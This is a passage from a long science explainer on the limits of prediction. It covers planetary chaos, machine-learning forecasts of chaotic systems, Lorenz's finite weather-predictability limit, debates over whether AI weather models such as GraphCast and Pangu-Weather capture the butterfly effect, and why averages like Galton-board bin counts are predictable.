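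The Sun will become a red giant in about 5 billion years, which is 1,000 Lyapunov times for the planets' orbits. By the rule given earlier, following the planets that far would require knowing their starting positions to over 430 digits. The astronomers Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau therefore calculated probabilities in *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth* (2009). They ran 2,501 simulations over 5 billion years, each with slightly different starting values consistent with what astronomers know. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough for the planet to collide with Venus or the Sun. In one of those runs, the disturbance spread to all the inner planets after about 3.3 billion years and made it possible for Mercury, Venus or Mars to hit the Earth.

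The 1% describes our uncertainty about a single Solar System. If Newton's and Einstein's laws fully govern the planets' motion, Mercury's future may already be determined, but it depends on the planets' positions and velocities to more digits than astronomers have measured.

### Forecasting without the equations

All of these forecasts start from known equations. Machine learning can also forecast a system whose equations are unknown, if there are enough records of its behaviour.

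Reservoir computing was the method that first drew wide attention to this. A reservoir is a network of artificial neurons with fixed, random connections. Researchers feed it a recorded series one measurement at a time, and the network's state changes according to a rule such as

r(t+1) = tanh(A r(t) + W u(t))

where r is the list of the neurons' activity levels, u is the measurement, and A and W are fixed tables of random numbers. Because each state depends on the one before, the network retains traces of earlier measurements. A final table of numbers, P, turns the state into a prediction of the next measurement. Only P needs training, and ordinary linear regression is enough to find it. To forecast further, the program feeds each prediction back into the network as if it were a new measurement.

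*Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017) applied the method to Lorenz's convection equations. The forecasts followed the true path for a while, then diverged from it as small errors grew. In 2018 Jaideep Pathak, Edward Ott and their colleagues at the University of Maryland forecast a much larger system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes an unsteady flame front. Their forecasts stayed accurate for about eight Lyapunov times, even though the network wasn't given the equation. *Long-term prediction of chaotic systems with recurrent neural networks* (2020) put the best horizon achieved up to then slightly lower, at five or six Lyapunov times.

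The Maryland group's achievement was to learn the equation's behaviour from data alone. Its forecast of eight Lyapunov times was within the limits set by chaos. Errors grow about 3,000-fold in that time, so a forecast can last that long if it starts with three to four more digits of accuracy than it needs at the end, and the group's simulated data had far more digits than that. A program that has the equations and uses ordinary double precision can follow a chaotic system for up to 37 Lyapunov times.

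*Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) adapts the horizon formula to a learned model by treating the model's single-step error as the initial error. Better training reduces this error and so extends the horizon. The paper also suggests extending the horizon by reducing the "effective chaos" that the model has to deal with. This suggestion is less convincing, because two real states that differ slightly will separate at the rate λ whatever the model does. A model whose forecasts from those two states stayed close together would understate the uncertainty and describe the system wrongly.

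The 2020 paper on recurrent networks reported an "arbitrarily long" horizon, but the reservoir received occasional new measurements of the true state. Each measurement restores precision lost to chaos. This method is useful for tracking a system as it changes, but it produces a series of short forecasts. It can't predict the distant future today because the later measurements don't exist yet.

### Pretrained forecasters

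A reservoir has to learn each new system from scratch. More recent models train on many systems and then forecast an unfamiliar one from a short record, with no further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

*Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) tested Chronos, a general forecasting model not trained specifically on chaotic systems. Chronos forecast them successfully for up to one Lyapunov time. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, then trained a model only on chaotic systems. They started with 129 published systems, changed their parameters at random and joined them in pairs so that one system drove the other. They kept the roughly 20,000 combinations that remained chaotic. They tested the model on about 9,300 systems built from 20 of the original systems, which they had left out of the training.

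Panda forecast these unfamiliar systems more accurately than general-purpose models did. It also forecast real recordings of a double pendulum, electronic circuits and the postures of crawling worms. Its errors fell as the number of different systems in the training data rose, even when the total amount of data stayed the same. Lai and colleagues measured horizons in time steps matched to each system's main rhythm, so the results don't convert to a single number of Lyapunov times. They also found that Panda's forecasts eventually settle towards an average value. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) found that Panda predicted several cycles of a model food chain accurately but could not reliably detect a coming collapse.

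DynaMix, from Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, is much smaller, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers against Panda's 21 million. It was trained on 34 systems. Over ten time steps, it was about as accurate as the best of the larger models. It is mainly meant to reproduce a system's typical long-run behaviour after the exact forecast has failed, and it did this better than all the larger models.

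PathFM produces many possible futures instead of one. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (*PathFM*, 2026) compared it with Panda on 135 chaotic systems. At 128 steps, the average error was 24.4% for Panda and 21.5% for PathFM. Based on interpolation between the published figures, PathFM reaches 24.4% error at about 180 steps, roughly 40% further ahead than Panda. It also reproduced the systems' long-run behaviour better than Panda did, but was still far from matching it.

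The few results reported in Lyapunov times are modest. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) describes a training-free method that outperformed fully trained models on 135 systems. Its forecasts stayed within a fairly strict tolerance for just over one unit of time on average, where the unit is presumably the Lyapunov time. According to the same paper, chaotic systems usually become unpredictable in practice after three to five Lyapunov times. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) has a language model forecast several Lyapunov times ahead from a record about one Lyapunov time long, but the length of a forecast doesn't show how long it stays accurate.

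These results fall well short of the older record of eight Lyapunov times, but the Maryland group's reservoir had an easier task. It had a long, clean record of the system it was forecasting, while the pretrained models had only a short record of a system they had not been trained on. When a forecast fails after one Lyapunov time, its error has grown by a factor of only 2.7, so most of the error was there almost from the start. Better models could therefore improve these forecasts a good deal before reaching the limit set by the data. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that dynamical systems theory can help show where the upper limit lies for any forecasting model.

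### Neural networks for three bodies

Three-body systems allow a cleaner test of what learning adds, because their equations are known. In *Newton versus the machine*, Breen and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on solutions from a very precise solver like the one Boekholt and his colleagues used. Over a limited period, the network gave accurate positions up to 100 million times faster than a leading conventional solver. Producing the training examples with the precise solver was slow, so the network saves time overall when someone needs many similar solutions. AI weather models gain speed in the same way.

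In *Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 160,000 triple-star systems, in which two stars orbit each other closely and a third circles them at a distance. All the systems started near the boundary between arrangements that last and arrangements that break up. The researchers compared forecasts of whether a system would hold together for up to 10,000 of the outer star's orbits with forecasts of its detailed motion.

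A standard astrophysics formula, using only the starting conditions, correctly classified 62% of the groups of near-identical systems as stable or not, and the best learned model classified 81%. The models did much better when they were also given data on the early motion. The best one ranked a stable system above an unstable one 96.5% of the time after 480 outer orbits, and 98.5% of the time after 2,560. Detailed forecasts were much less successful, with errors accumulating over the length of the forecast in every model Wan and colleagues tested.

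The two results are compatible because answering a yes-or-no question takes far less information than predicting an exact path. A system whose orbits are already swinging widely is likely to break up, whichever path it takes.

### Digits that nobody measured

Learning can supply equations that nobody has, as it did for the crawling worms, and it can replace a slow calculation with a fast one. It can also reduce noise by using a series of past measurements to estimate the present state more accurately than the latest measurement alone, though chaos limits how much this helps.

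Take the doubling map again, and suppose a forecaster knows the rule exactly but measures each value with an independent error of typical size ε. The latest measurement gives the present value to within ε. The one before it has to be doubled to bring it up to date, which doubles its error to 2ε, and the one before that contributes an error of 4ε. The best combination of all of them has an error of

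ε / √(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = ε√(3/4) ≈ 0.87ε

Even an infinitely long record thus reduces the error by only 13%, which extends the forecast by about a fifth of a step.

More frequent measurements help more. With 100 independent measurements in each Lyapunov time, the same calculation reduces the error to about a seventh and adds nearly two Lyapunov times to the forecast. Almost all of this gain comes from the last two Lyapunov times of data, because the errors in older measurements grow too large when the forecaster projects them forward to the present. A longer record can still help someone learn the rule, but it adds almost nothing for a forecaster who already knows it.

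The rest of the forecast depends on digits of the present state that are too small for the measurements to detect. For almost every starting number in the doubling map, the digits follow no pattern, so training on the known digits doesn't help predict the next one.

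## How far ahead can the weather be forecast, and have AI models moved the limit?

In the doubling map, each extra binary digit of the starting number extends the forecast by one step. The weather may be harder to predict, because the atmosphere contains motions of every size, from storms thousands of kilometres across to eddies smaller than a fingernail, and errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones. Lorenz argued in 1969 that in such a system, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and that the total extension has a fixed limit, however many improvements are made.

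Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, considered a fluid with motions of many sizes. Two states of the fluid that differ only by a small observational error become, within a finite time, as different as two states picked at random. Reducing the initial error does not lengthen that time unless the error is removed entirely. He estimated that motions the size of a cumulus cloud are predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days, and the largest motions for a few weeks.

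In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) gave this behaviour its name to distinguish it from the ordinary chaos of the 1963 model. They argue that Lorenz had it in mind when he asked in a 1972 lecture whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

### Why the delays add up to a finite time

An eddy's turnover time is roughly its size, ℓ, divided by the speed, u, at which the fluid in it moves. In Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence, published in 1941, the speed is proportional to the cube root of the size, so

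turnover time = ℓ/u ∝ ℓ/ℓ^(1/3) = ℓ^(2/3)

An eddy half as large therefore turns over in 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, of the time. An error in one eddy spreads to eddies twice as large in a time proportional to the turnover time. Suppose the last step, into the largest eddies, takes a time D. The step before it takes 0.63D, the one before that 0.63 × 0.63D, and so on down to the smallest eddies. The total is

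T = D(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = D/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7D

The error reaches the largest eddies after at most 2.7D, however small the eddies it starts in. If D were five days, the limit would be 13.5 days. The last five steps account for 90% of this time and the last ten for 99%, so a forecaster who knows every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size would gain almost no forecast time by measuring smaller ones.

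*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) applies the same reasoning to computer models. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose a model with perfect observations can forecast storms seven days ahead, and that halving the width of the boxes doubles the speed at which errors grow. The first halving would extend the forecast to 10.5 days and the second to 12.25, and even an infinitely powerful computer could not extend it beyond 14.

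Whether the series has a finite sum depends on how the fluid's energy is divided between large and small eddies. Physicists describe this division by a spectrum, E(k), where k is the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain that if the delay depends only on k and E(k), there is only one way to combine them that gives a time:

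delay ∝ 1/√(k³E(k))

If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), each halving of size multiplies the delay by 2^(−(3−p)/2). The table shows the result for three spectra.

| Energy spectrum | Each halving of size multiplies the delay by | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−5/3) (Kolmogorov) | 0.63 | 2.7D |
| k^(−7/3) | 0.79 | 4.8D |
| k^(−3) | 1 | no limit |

With a k^(−3) spectrum, each halving adds the same delay, so the returns are logarithmic, as in ordinary chaos. The real atmosphere's spectrum is close to k^(−3) for motions larger than a few hundred kilometres and close to k^(−5/3) for smaller ones, so the case for a finite limit depends mainly on the smaller motions. But there may be a finite limit even with a k^(−3) spectrum. When Leung and colleagues reran Lorenz's calculation for that spectrum, the delays still shrank by about 3% per halving, and in direct simulations of a two-dimensional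 fluid they shrank by about 15%.

Nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have a finite forecast horizon in three dimensions. Palmer explains that the question is related to an unsolved problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. In two dimensions, mathematicians have proved that there is no such horizon, because a forecast can be made to last as long as you like if the initial error is small enough.

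Leung and colleagues reconcile this proof with Lorenz's argument. By this proof, an error can grow by no more than a certain factor in a given time. But for spectra shallower than k^(−3), that factor rises as a model includes smaller eddies, until the model includes eddies so small that viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, smooths them away. In air near the ground, these eddies are about half a millimetre across and turn over in about a fiftieth of a second. Errors confined to smaller scales grow at a fixed exponential rate, as in ordinary chaos. A forecaster could therefore get past Lorenz's limit in principle, but each further tenfold reduction in error would probably add less than a second to the forecast.

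### From molecules to kilometre-wide eddies

A forecaster trying to remove those last errors would have to account for the motion of molecules. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether this motion alone could make turbulence unpredictable. Physicists normally leave the resulting thermal noise out of their equations because it is so weak. In the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, its strength is about 10⁻³⁹, in units where the largest eddies have a size and speed of 1.

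The Reynolds number, which is higher when viscosity matters less to the large eddies, is about 230 million for this layer of air. The best simulations of the full equations with thermal noise reach only about 500, so Bandak and colleagues used a shell model, which represents all the motion at each size by a single complex number. Each shell stands for eddies half as large as those in the shell before it, and exchanges energy with neighbouring shells.

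They ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, with different random noise each time. The runs diverged first in the smallest eddies, and the divergence then moved up through the sizes, much as Lorenz had described. For eddies larger than about 10 cm, the time it took to reach size ℓ was

t ≈ 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

where ε is the rate at which the turbulence turns its energy into heat. With Bandak and colleagues' value of 0.04 m²/s³, the noise reaches eddies the size of a coffee mug in about two seconds and eddies a kilometre across in about 17 minutes. The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula.

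It also doesn't affect the range of outcomes. Two different kinds of noise led to the same probability distribution, and for eddies a few millimetres across, the spread was more than 10,000 times what thermal noise could produce directly. As the noise shrinks toward zero in an ordinary chaotic system, the outcome becomes certain, but in the shell model it stays random if the viscosity shrinks toward zero too. Physicists call this persistent randomness spontaneous stochasticity.

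It arises because the equations for a fluid without viscosity can have many solutions from a single starting state. Norton's dome is a similar case, in which Newton's law allows a ball at rest to start sliding at any time. Newton's law gives no odds for when the ball will move, but in the shell model a trace of noise selects among the solutions with odds that don't depend on the kind of noise.

The noise must exceed a threshold, which Bandak and colleagues estimate as roughly e^(−√Re), where Re is the Reynolds number. For the air near the ground, the threshold has more than 6,000 zeros after the decimal point, while thermal noise has fewer than 40 and so far exceeds it. If Albrecht and Phillips are right that the randomness of air molecules is quantum, and if the wave function really collapses, then even Laplace's demon could not predict how a particular kilometre-wide eddy will be moving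 in half an hour.

This conclusion depends on how well the shell model represents real air. The model reproduces many features of turbulence, but it has no geometry, and Bandak and colleagues started it from states that already had structure at every size. They only conjecture that the result extends to the real equations. The largest eddies in their calculation are about a thousand times smaller than a storm system, so it doesn't estimate how long large weather patterns stay predictable.

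In a letter to Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng conclude that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because viscosity, the friction between molecules, destroys such a small disturbance. This is a good objection to the idea that the flap itself grows into a storm. It is weaker against the claim that the flap affects later weather, since the thermal noise in the shell model was also subject to viscosity and still changed the outcome. But a small disturbance may die away in calm air. Palmer, Döring and Seregin call the real butterfly effect intermittent in the atmosphere, so it should limit some forecasts much more than others.

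Butterflies may also be irrelevant because large weather systems contain far more energy than small ones. A tiny fractional error in a large system can therefore degrade a forecast as much as complete ignorance of the small ones. In simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that forecasts differed most at the longest wavelengths from the beginning. They suggest that errors in the large-scale flow, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest eddies, often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather.

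### Where the two weeks came from

Lorenz's series has a finite sum, but it does not give the length of D. Most estimates, as Lorenz (1982) noted, have come from twin experiments, in which researchers run a weather model twice from nearly identical states and measure how long the two runs take to become as different as two random days from the same season.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early model of the global atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, so they grew sevenfold in two weeks. At the time, that was about enough to ruin a forecast.

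Charney's figure described how long forecasts could last with observations of a certain quality. If errors always doubled every five days, observations ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by almost 17 days. Lorenz's calculation, which gave slightly more than two weeks, instead described a limit that no observations, however accurate, could extend. Meteorologists now call the first kind of limit practical predictability and the second intrinsic predictability. Because both estimates came to about two weeks, people have often treated them as the same limit.

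Forecasters usually measure practical predictability by how well they can forecast the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. A map of this height shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather. Forecasters score the forecast with the anomaly correlation, which compares its departures from the seasonal average with the actual ones. The score is 1 for a perfect forecast and near 0 for a useless one, and by convention a forecast counts as useful as long as its score stays above 0.6.

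*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that, by this standard, the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gave useful forecasts about 10 days ahead in 2018, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Forecasts of hurricane tracks improved even more. In 2016, the US National Hurricane Center's five-day track forecasts in the Atlantic had a smaller average error than its two-day forecasts had in 1990.

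Zhang and colleagues then estimated how much further ahead forecasts could reach. They ran the ECMWF model, with boxes 9 km wide, from six starting dates. For each date they made ten forecasts whose starting states differed by as much as current measurement errors allow, and ten more whose starting states differed by a tenth as much. They also ran one pair of forecasts in an American model with 3 km boxes.

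In one case, the model's 15-day forecast from 24 December 2015 missed a cold spell in northern Europe. One of the runs with the smaller differences missed it too, and predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures turned out normal or slightly mild. The two forecasts differed from each other as much as from the actual weather. Overall, Zhang and colleagues concluded that cutting the initial error to a tenth would extend forecasts of large weather systems by up to five days, and forecasts of thunderstorms by much less.

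| Estimate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Charney's early global model, 1966 | about 14 days |
| Lorenz's idealised turbulence, 1969 | slightly over 14 days |
| ECMWF forecasts, late 1980s | 7 days |
| ECMWF forecasts, 2018 | about 10 days |
| Zhang and colleagues, initial errors cut to a tenth | up to 15 days |
| Twin experiments with fine-grained models, middle latitudes | 17 days |
| Twin experiments with fine-grained models, tropics | over 20 days |
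| Ensemble forecasts | about 23 days |

An ensemble forecast stays useful for longer than a single forecast because it gives a range of possible outcomes. ECMWF runs about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and averaging them removes details on which they disagree. The spread between them also shows how far to trust the forecast on a particular day. Palmer notes that the two-week limit is an average, and that some states of the atmosphere are predictable for longer. Buizza, in *Living with the butterfly effect*, reports that ECMWF's monthly ensemble forecasts have improved a good deal since 2004, especially for large, slow features such as the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of tropical rain that moves eastwards over several weeks. The two-week limit doesn't settle whether climate, an average over many years, can be predicted.

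### Weather models that learn from the past

The newest weather models learn from records instead of solving the equations of fluid motion. Most are neural networks that take the state of the atmosphere, x, and predict the state a fixed time later:

x(t + Δt) = F(x(t))

The time step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. For a longer forecast, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next starting state, as reservoir computers do. The training data are about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

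*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models beat the best physics-based ones on standard measures of accuracy for up to 10 days ahead, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. ECMWF now has its own AI models. But AI models have trouble with extremes rarer than any in their training data, and they have not made forecasts useful much further ahead. Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI model, stays above the 0.6 standard for 9.3 days when it uses 24-hour steps, which is close to what ECMWF's physics-based model achieved in 2018.

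### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead an AI model could forecast the weather if it started from the best possible initial state. They used a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast model that divides the globe into boxes one degree wide. They chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data.

For each starting time, they ran a forecast and measured its error against what the weather had later done. They then calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would have affected the error, and adjusted the state accordingly:

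new state = old state − η × ∂(error)/∂(state)

where η controls the size of the adjustment. They repeated this hundreds of times for each forecast. At first they fitted only two days of weather, and then lengthened the period by three days at a time until it reached 14 days.

The adjusted states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in all 732 cases. Vonich and Hakim then repeated the procedure for 61 of the starting times, using higher-precision arithmetic and 32 days of later weather. These forecasts were as accurate at 15 days as ordinary forecasts are at 5. They stayed above the 0.6 standard for 27.5 days and were detectably better than chance for 33.

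The procedure had already used the weather from almost all of that period. In the runs fitted to 14 days, errors began to grow at the ordinary rate as soon as the fitted period ended, and the advantage was gone by about day 30. A new forecast started on day 14 from a good estimate of that day's weather would lose accuracy in roughly the same way.

Forecasters cannot apply the method in advance, because it needs data on weather that hasn't happened yet. They also cannot reuse old adjustments, because the adjustments changed almost completely within a few days. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced errors by only 1–2%. Fitting more than two weeks of weather also required adjustments too fine for ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits, and no thermometer or satellite measures the atmosphere that finely.

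Vonich and Hakim therefore claim only that good starting states exist, but they argue that even this is surprising. If errors in small eddies inevitably ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting state on a one-degree grid, which leaves those eddies out, should lead to a good forecast a month later. They think the simplest explanation is that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for that long, and that small-scale errors affect it only weakly.

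The doubling map shows why this inference is unreliable. Suppose a random kick of up to 0.01 in either direction follows each doubling. Nobody can forecast such a sequence for more than about six or seven steps. But anyone who later sees the whole sequence can find a starting number from which doubling alone, without any kicks, always stays within 0.01 of it. To imitate a kick of 0.008 at the third step, for example, they add 0.001 to the starting number, because three doublings turn 0.001 into 0.008. Later kicks of the same size need even smaller additions.

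GraphCast's starting state could perhaps be adjusted in the same way. When Vonich and Hakim ran the model from nearly identical states, the differences doubled about once a day, so a change of one part in a million would become a full-sized difference after about 20 days. Someone who knew the later weather could choose such changes to make up for GraphCast's mistakes and for everything its grid leaves out. The atmosphere is much more complicated than the doubling map, and nobody has shown how much of the improvement comes from such adjustments. But the existence of a starting state that produces a good forecast does not by itself show that the weather was predictable.

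Vonich and Hakim also ran a second model, Pangu-Weather, from the same 732 adjusted states. At four days, when the benefit to Pangu-Weather was greatest, the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather should have benefited more if the adjusted states were simply closer to the true state of the atmosphere, which suggests that some of the correction was specific to GraphCast.

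The comparison was slightly unfair to the adjusted states, because Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two consecutive states that GraphCast takes as input and leaves out some of the variables. Part of the correction also looks physically real. On average, it strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements suggest that the reanalysis makes this circulation too weak. A better reconstruction of the present state could therefore improve ordinary forecasts somewhat, though the test gives no reason to expect skillful forecasts a month ahead.

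### The missing butterfly

Palmer describes a 2023 experiment that gives another, more basic reason to doubt that an AI model can measure the limit of predictability in the atmosphere. Tobias Selz and George Craig compared Pangu-Weather, an AI model, with a physics-based model called ICON. When the starting errors were as large as those in real forecasts, the two models behaved similarly. Selz and Craig then made the starting errors a thousand times smaller. In ICON, these small errors grew extremely fast and closed much of the gap with the larger ones within a day or two. In Pangu-Weather, they grew slowly, at the same rate as large errors.

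A thousandfold improvement in observations would extend forecasts by about ten days if errors grew as they do in Pangu-Weather, assuming they double once a day. If errors grow as they do in ICON, most of that gain would disappear almost immediately. In later tests, Selz and Craig found the same discrepancy in AI models of very different designs.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data. A reanalysis leaves out small and fast motions, and sampling it every 24 hours for training leaves out even more of them. A model trained this way can learn how small motions affect large ones on average without learning how errors in the small ones grow. They argue that this is also a major reason AI forecasts are so accurate.

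They tested the idea on a simple system that Lorenz devised in 1996, with 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale motion. They trained twelve neural networks of the same design on different selections of the data. The network given the least information, only the slow variables at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and had no butterfly effect. The network given all the data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

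The networks trained on coarse data could also run backwards. In a similar model trained on real weather, "forecasts" of the past stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. Such backward forecasts should be practically impossible for the real atmosphere, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states. A physics-based model becomes unstable when run in reverse. The AI models had evidently learned a smoother and more reversible system than the one that produced the data.

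Hassanzadeh and colleagues then compared the four versions of Pangu-Weather, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the time step shortened, small errors grew faster and began to spread from small scales to large ones. With 1-hour steps, error growth approached that of ICON, but the forecast stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

The drop from 9.3 to 2.0 days is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1-hour version takes 48 steps to reach day two, while the 24-hour version takes about nine to reach the end of its useful range, so the 1-hour version has many more chances to add its own errors. It also produced more small-scale variation than the reanalysis contains, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat as a warning sign. They call its error growth "butterfly-like" rather than the real butterfly effect. The experiment on Lorenz's system is more convincing because it shows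 that extra steps alone don't produce the effect. Networks that were given only the slow variables still lacked it when they used the shortest time step.

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues compared four probabilistic AI models, which use random numbers to generate many possible forecasts, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Three (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS) are purely data-driven, while NeuralGCM combines a neural network with equations for the large-scale flow. Each model produced 50 five-day forecasts from 26 June 2021, a day of strong storms over North America. In all four, the differences between forecasts correctly shifted towards larger scales over time, but Chen and colleagues concluded that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid initial growth of small errors.

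The evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At wavelengths of about 400 km, its forecasts initially differed from one another less than a tenth as much as ECMWF's did, and these differences should have grown quickly but did not. The forecasts from the other three models already differed about as much as possible at that scale, so those differences could not grow. The results also come from a single starting date. The three data-driven models did show a different fault, failing to move energy from small scales to large ones as the physics-based ensemble does.

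### Does the limit belong to the atmosphere or to the models?

Researchers on both sides of the dispute agree that small errors do not grow rapidly in AI models. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the AI models may be right, and that small-scale errors matter less in the real atmosphere than meteorologists have assumed. Palmer takes this as a warning that AI models do not contain the physics of the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to the training data, but they add that an AI model is not necessarily wrong when its results differ from those of a physics-based model. Scientists have learned about error growth largely from physics-based simulations, which also have faults.

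The accuracy of today's forecasts cannot settle the question, because the two kinds of model would give different results only if the starting errors were far smaller than they are now. Palmer explains that current observations already leave the smallest motions in a weather model almost completely unknown, so errors there cannot grow further. Forecasts fail mainly because of errors in the large-scale flow, which grow at similar rates in both kinds of model.

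An experiment on the atmosphere itself would need two nearly identical atmospheres. The closest substitute is to search the records for two days with nearly the same weather worldwide and see how quickly the weather diverged afterward. Good matches are so rare that forecasting from them would require about 10³⁰ years of data, according to one estimate cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues.

The case for some intrinsic limit is still stronger. It rests on the energy in the atmosphere's small motions and on simulations with several independent physics-based models. The case for a month of predictability rests on starting states that nobody could have found without knowing the later weather. The figure of two weeks is less certain, because Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, including the one that powers storms outside the tropics, and the best recent twin experiments give 17 days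 or more. If starting states chosen without hindsight repeatedly gave useful daily forecasts three or four weeks ahead, that would be strong evidence for Vonich and Hakim's view, but Vonich and Hakim have not yet found a way to identify such states.

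## Why can averages be predicted when individual paths cannot?

Nobody can forecast in July whether it will rain in London on 15 January, but everyone knows January will be colder than July. January's average temperature is an aggregate, which is a total, average or frequency over many components or a long time. Aggregates are often far easier to predict than the individual events behind them, for two reasons. Independent errors tend to cancel when added, and a chaotic system can have stable long-run statistics even though nobody can predict its exact path.

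### How independent errors cancel

Suppose a total is the sum of N independent contributions, each with an average size m and a typical deviation s. Some contributions are above average and some below, so their deviations partly cancel. The squares of independent deviations add, which gives the total a typical deviation of s√N. As a share of the total, this is

s√N / (Nm) = (s/m) × 1/√N

A sum of a hundred times as many independent quantities fluctuates only a tenth as much relative to its size. This is why the average of many such quantities settles towards a fixed value, a result called the law of large numbers.

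The pressure of a gas comes from its molecules hitting the walls of the container. Quantum uncertainty makes each molecule's path unpredictable from its first collision, but the random variation in a count of n molecules is only about √n. Less than half a litre of air contains 10²² molecules, so its pressure is steady to about one part in 10¹¹. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger called this the √n rule in *What Is Life*, and stressed that a chemist's laws apply to enormous numbers of molecules of the same kind. They work much less well for small numbers. A cube of air a hundredth of a micrometre wide contains about 25 molecules, give or take 5, which is a variation of 20%.

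Averages are unusually insensitive to missing information. The LessWrong essay *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* considers yes-or-no questions about a list of a million binary digits. If 50 of the digits are unknown, a forecaster has only even odds of answering almost every possible question correctly. For example, a single unknown digit hides whether the number of 1s is odd or even. But someone who knows the other 999,950 digits of a random list can guess whether it has more 1s than 0s and be right about 99.8% of the time.

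### A Galton board

The statistician Francis Galton designed a device in the 1870s that shows this kind of regularity. Balls fall through staggered rows of pegs, bounce left or right at each row and collect in bins at the bottom. On a board with ten rows, a ball's bin depends on how many of its ten bounces go to the right. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of bounces, all equally likely if left and right are equally likely at each row. Of these, 252 have five bounces each way and end in the middle bin, so a ball has a 24.6% chance of landing there.

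The best forecast for a single ball is the middle bin, and it is wrong about three times out of four. If each of N balls has a chance p of landing in a particular bin, that bin should receive Np balls, with a typical deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). With 10,000 balls, the middle bin should receive about 2,460, give or take 43.

| Bounces to the right | Expected balls in each bin | Typical deviation | Deviation as a share |
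|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,461 | 43 | 1.8% |
| 4 or 6 | 2,051 | 40 | 2.0% |
| 3 or 7 | 1,172 | 32 | 2.7% |
| 2 or 8 | 439 | 20 | 4.7% |
| 1 or 9 | 98 | 10 | 10% |
| 0 or 10 | 10 | 3 | 32% |

The forecast is good for common outcomes but poor for rare ones, because few balls reach the outer bins and their deviations have less chance to cancel.

*Diffusion in the Lorentz gas* (2014) explains that a ball's left and right moves, though not true coin tosses, are roughly independent because its motion quickly loses its connection with earlier bounces. Friction also matters. On an ideal board with no friction and perfectly elastic bounces, the ball would keep speeding up on average, yet it would also return near its starting point infinitely many times.

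In *Galton Board*, Kozlov and Mitrofanova (2003) simulated the collisions directly. When the balls entered evenly across the width of the funnel, they piled up towards the sides and left two gaps near the centre instead of forming a bell curve. When the balls entered close to the centre, they usually formed a bell curve, but gaps appeared at certain degrees of bounciness.

Kozlov and Mitrofanova measured the width of the pile under one set of conditions, in eight runs of 10,000 balls and eight runs of a million. The widths ranged from 7.32 to 7.43 in the smaller runs and from 7.39 to 7.41 in the larger ones. More balls make the width more repeatable, but predicting it still requires the correct mechanics or a record of earlier balls.

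### The long-run statistics of chaos

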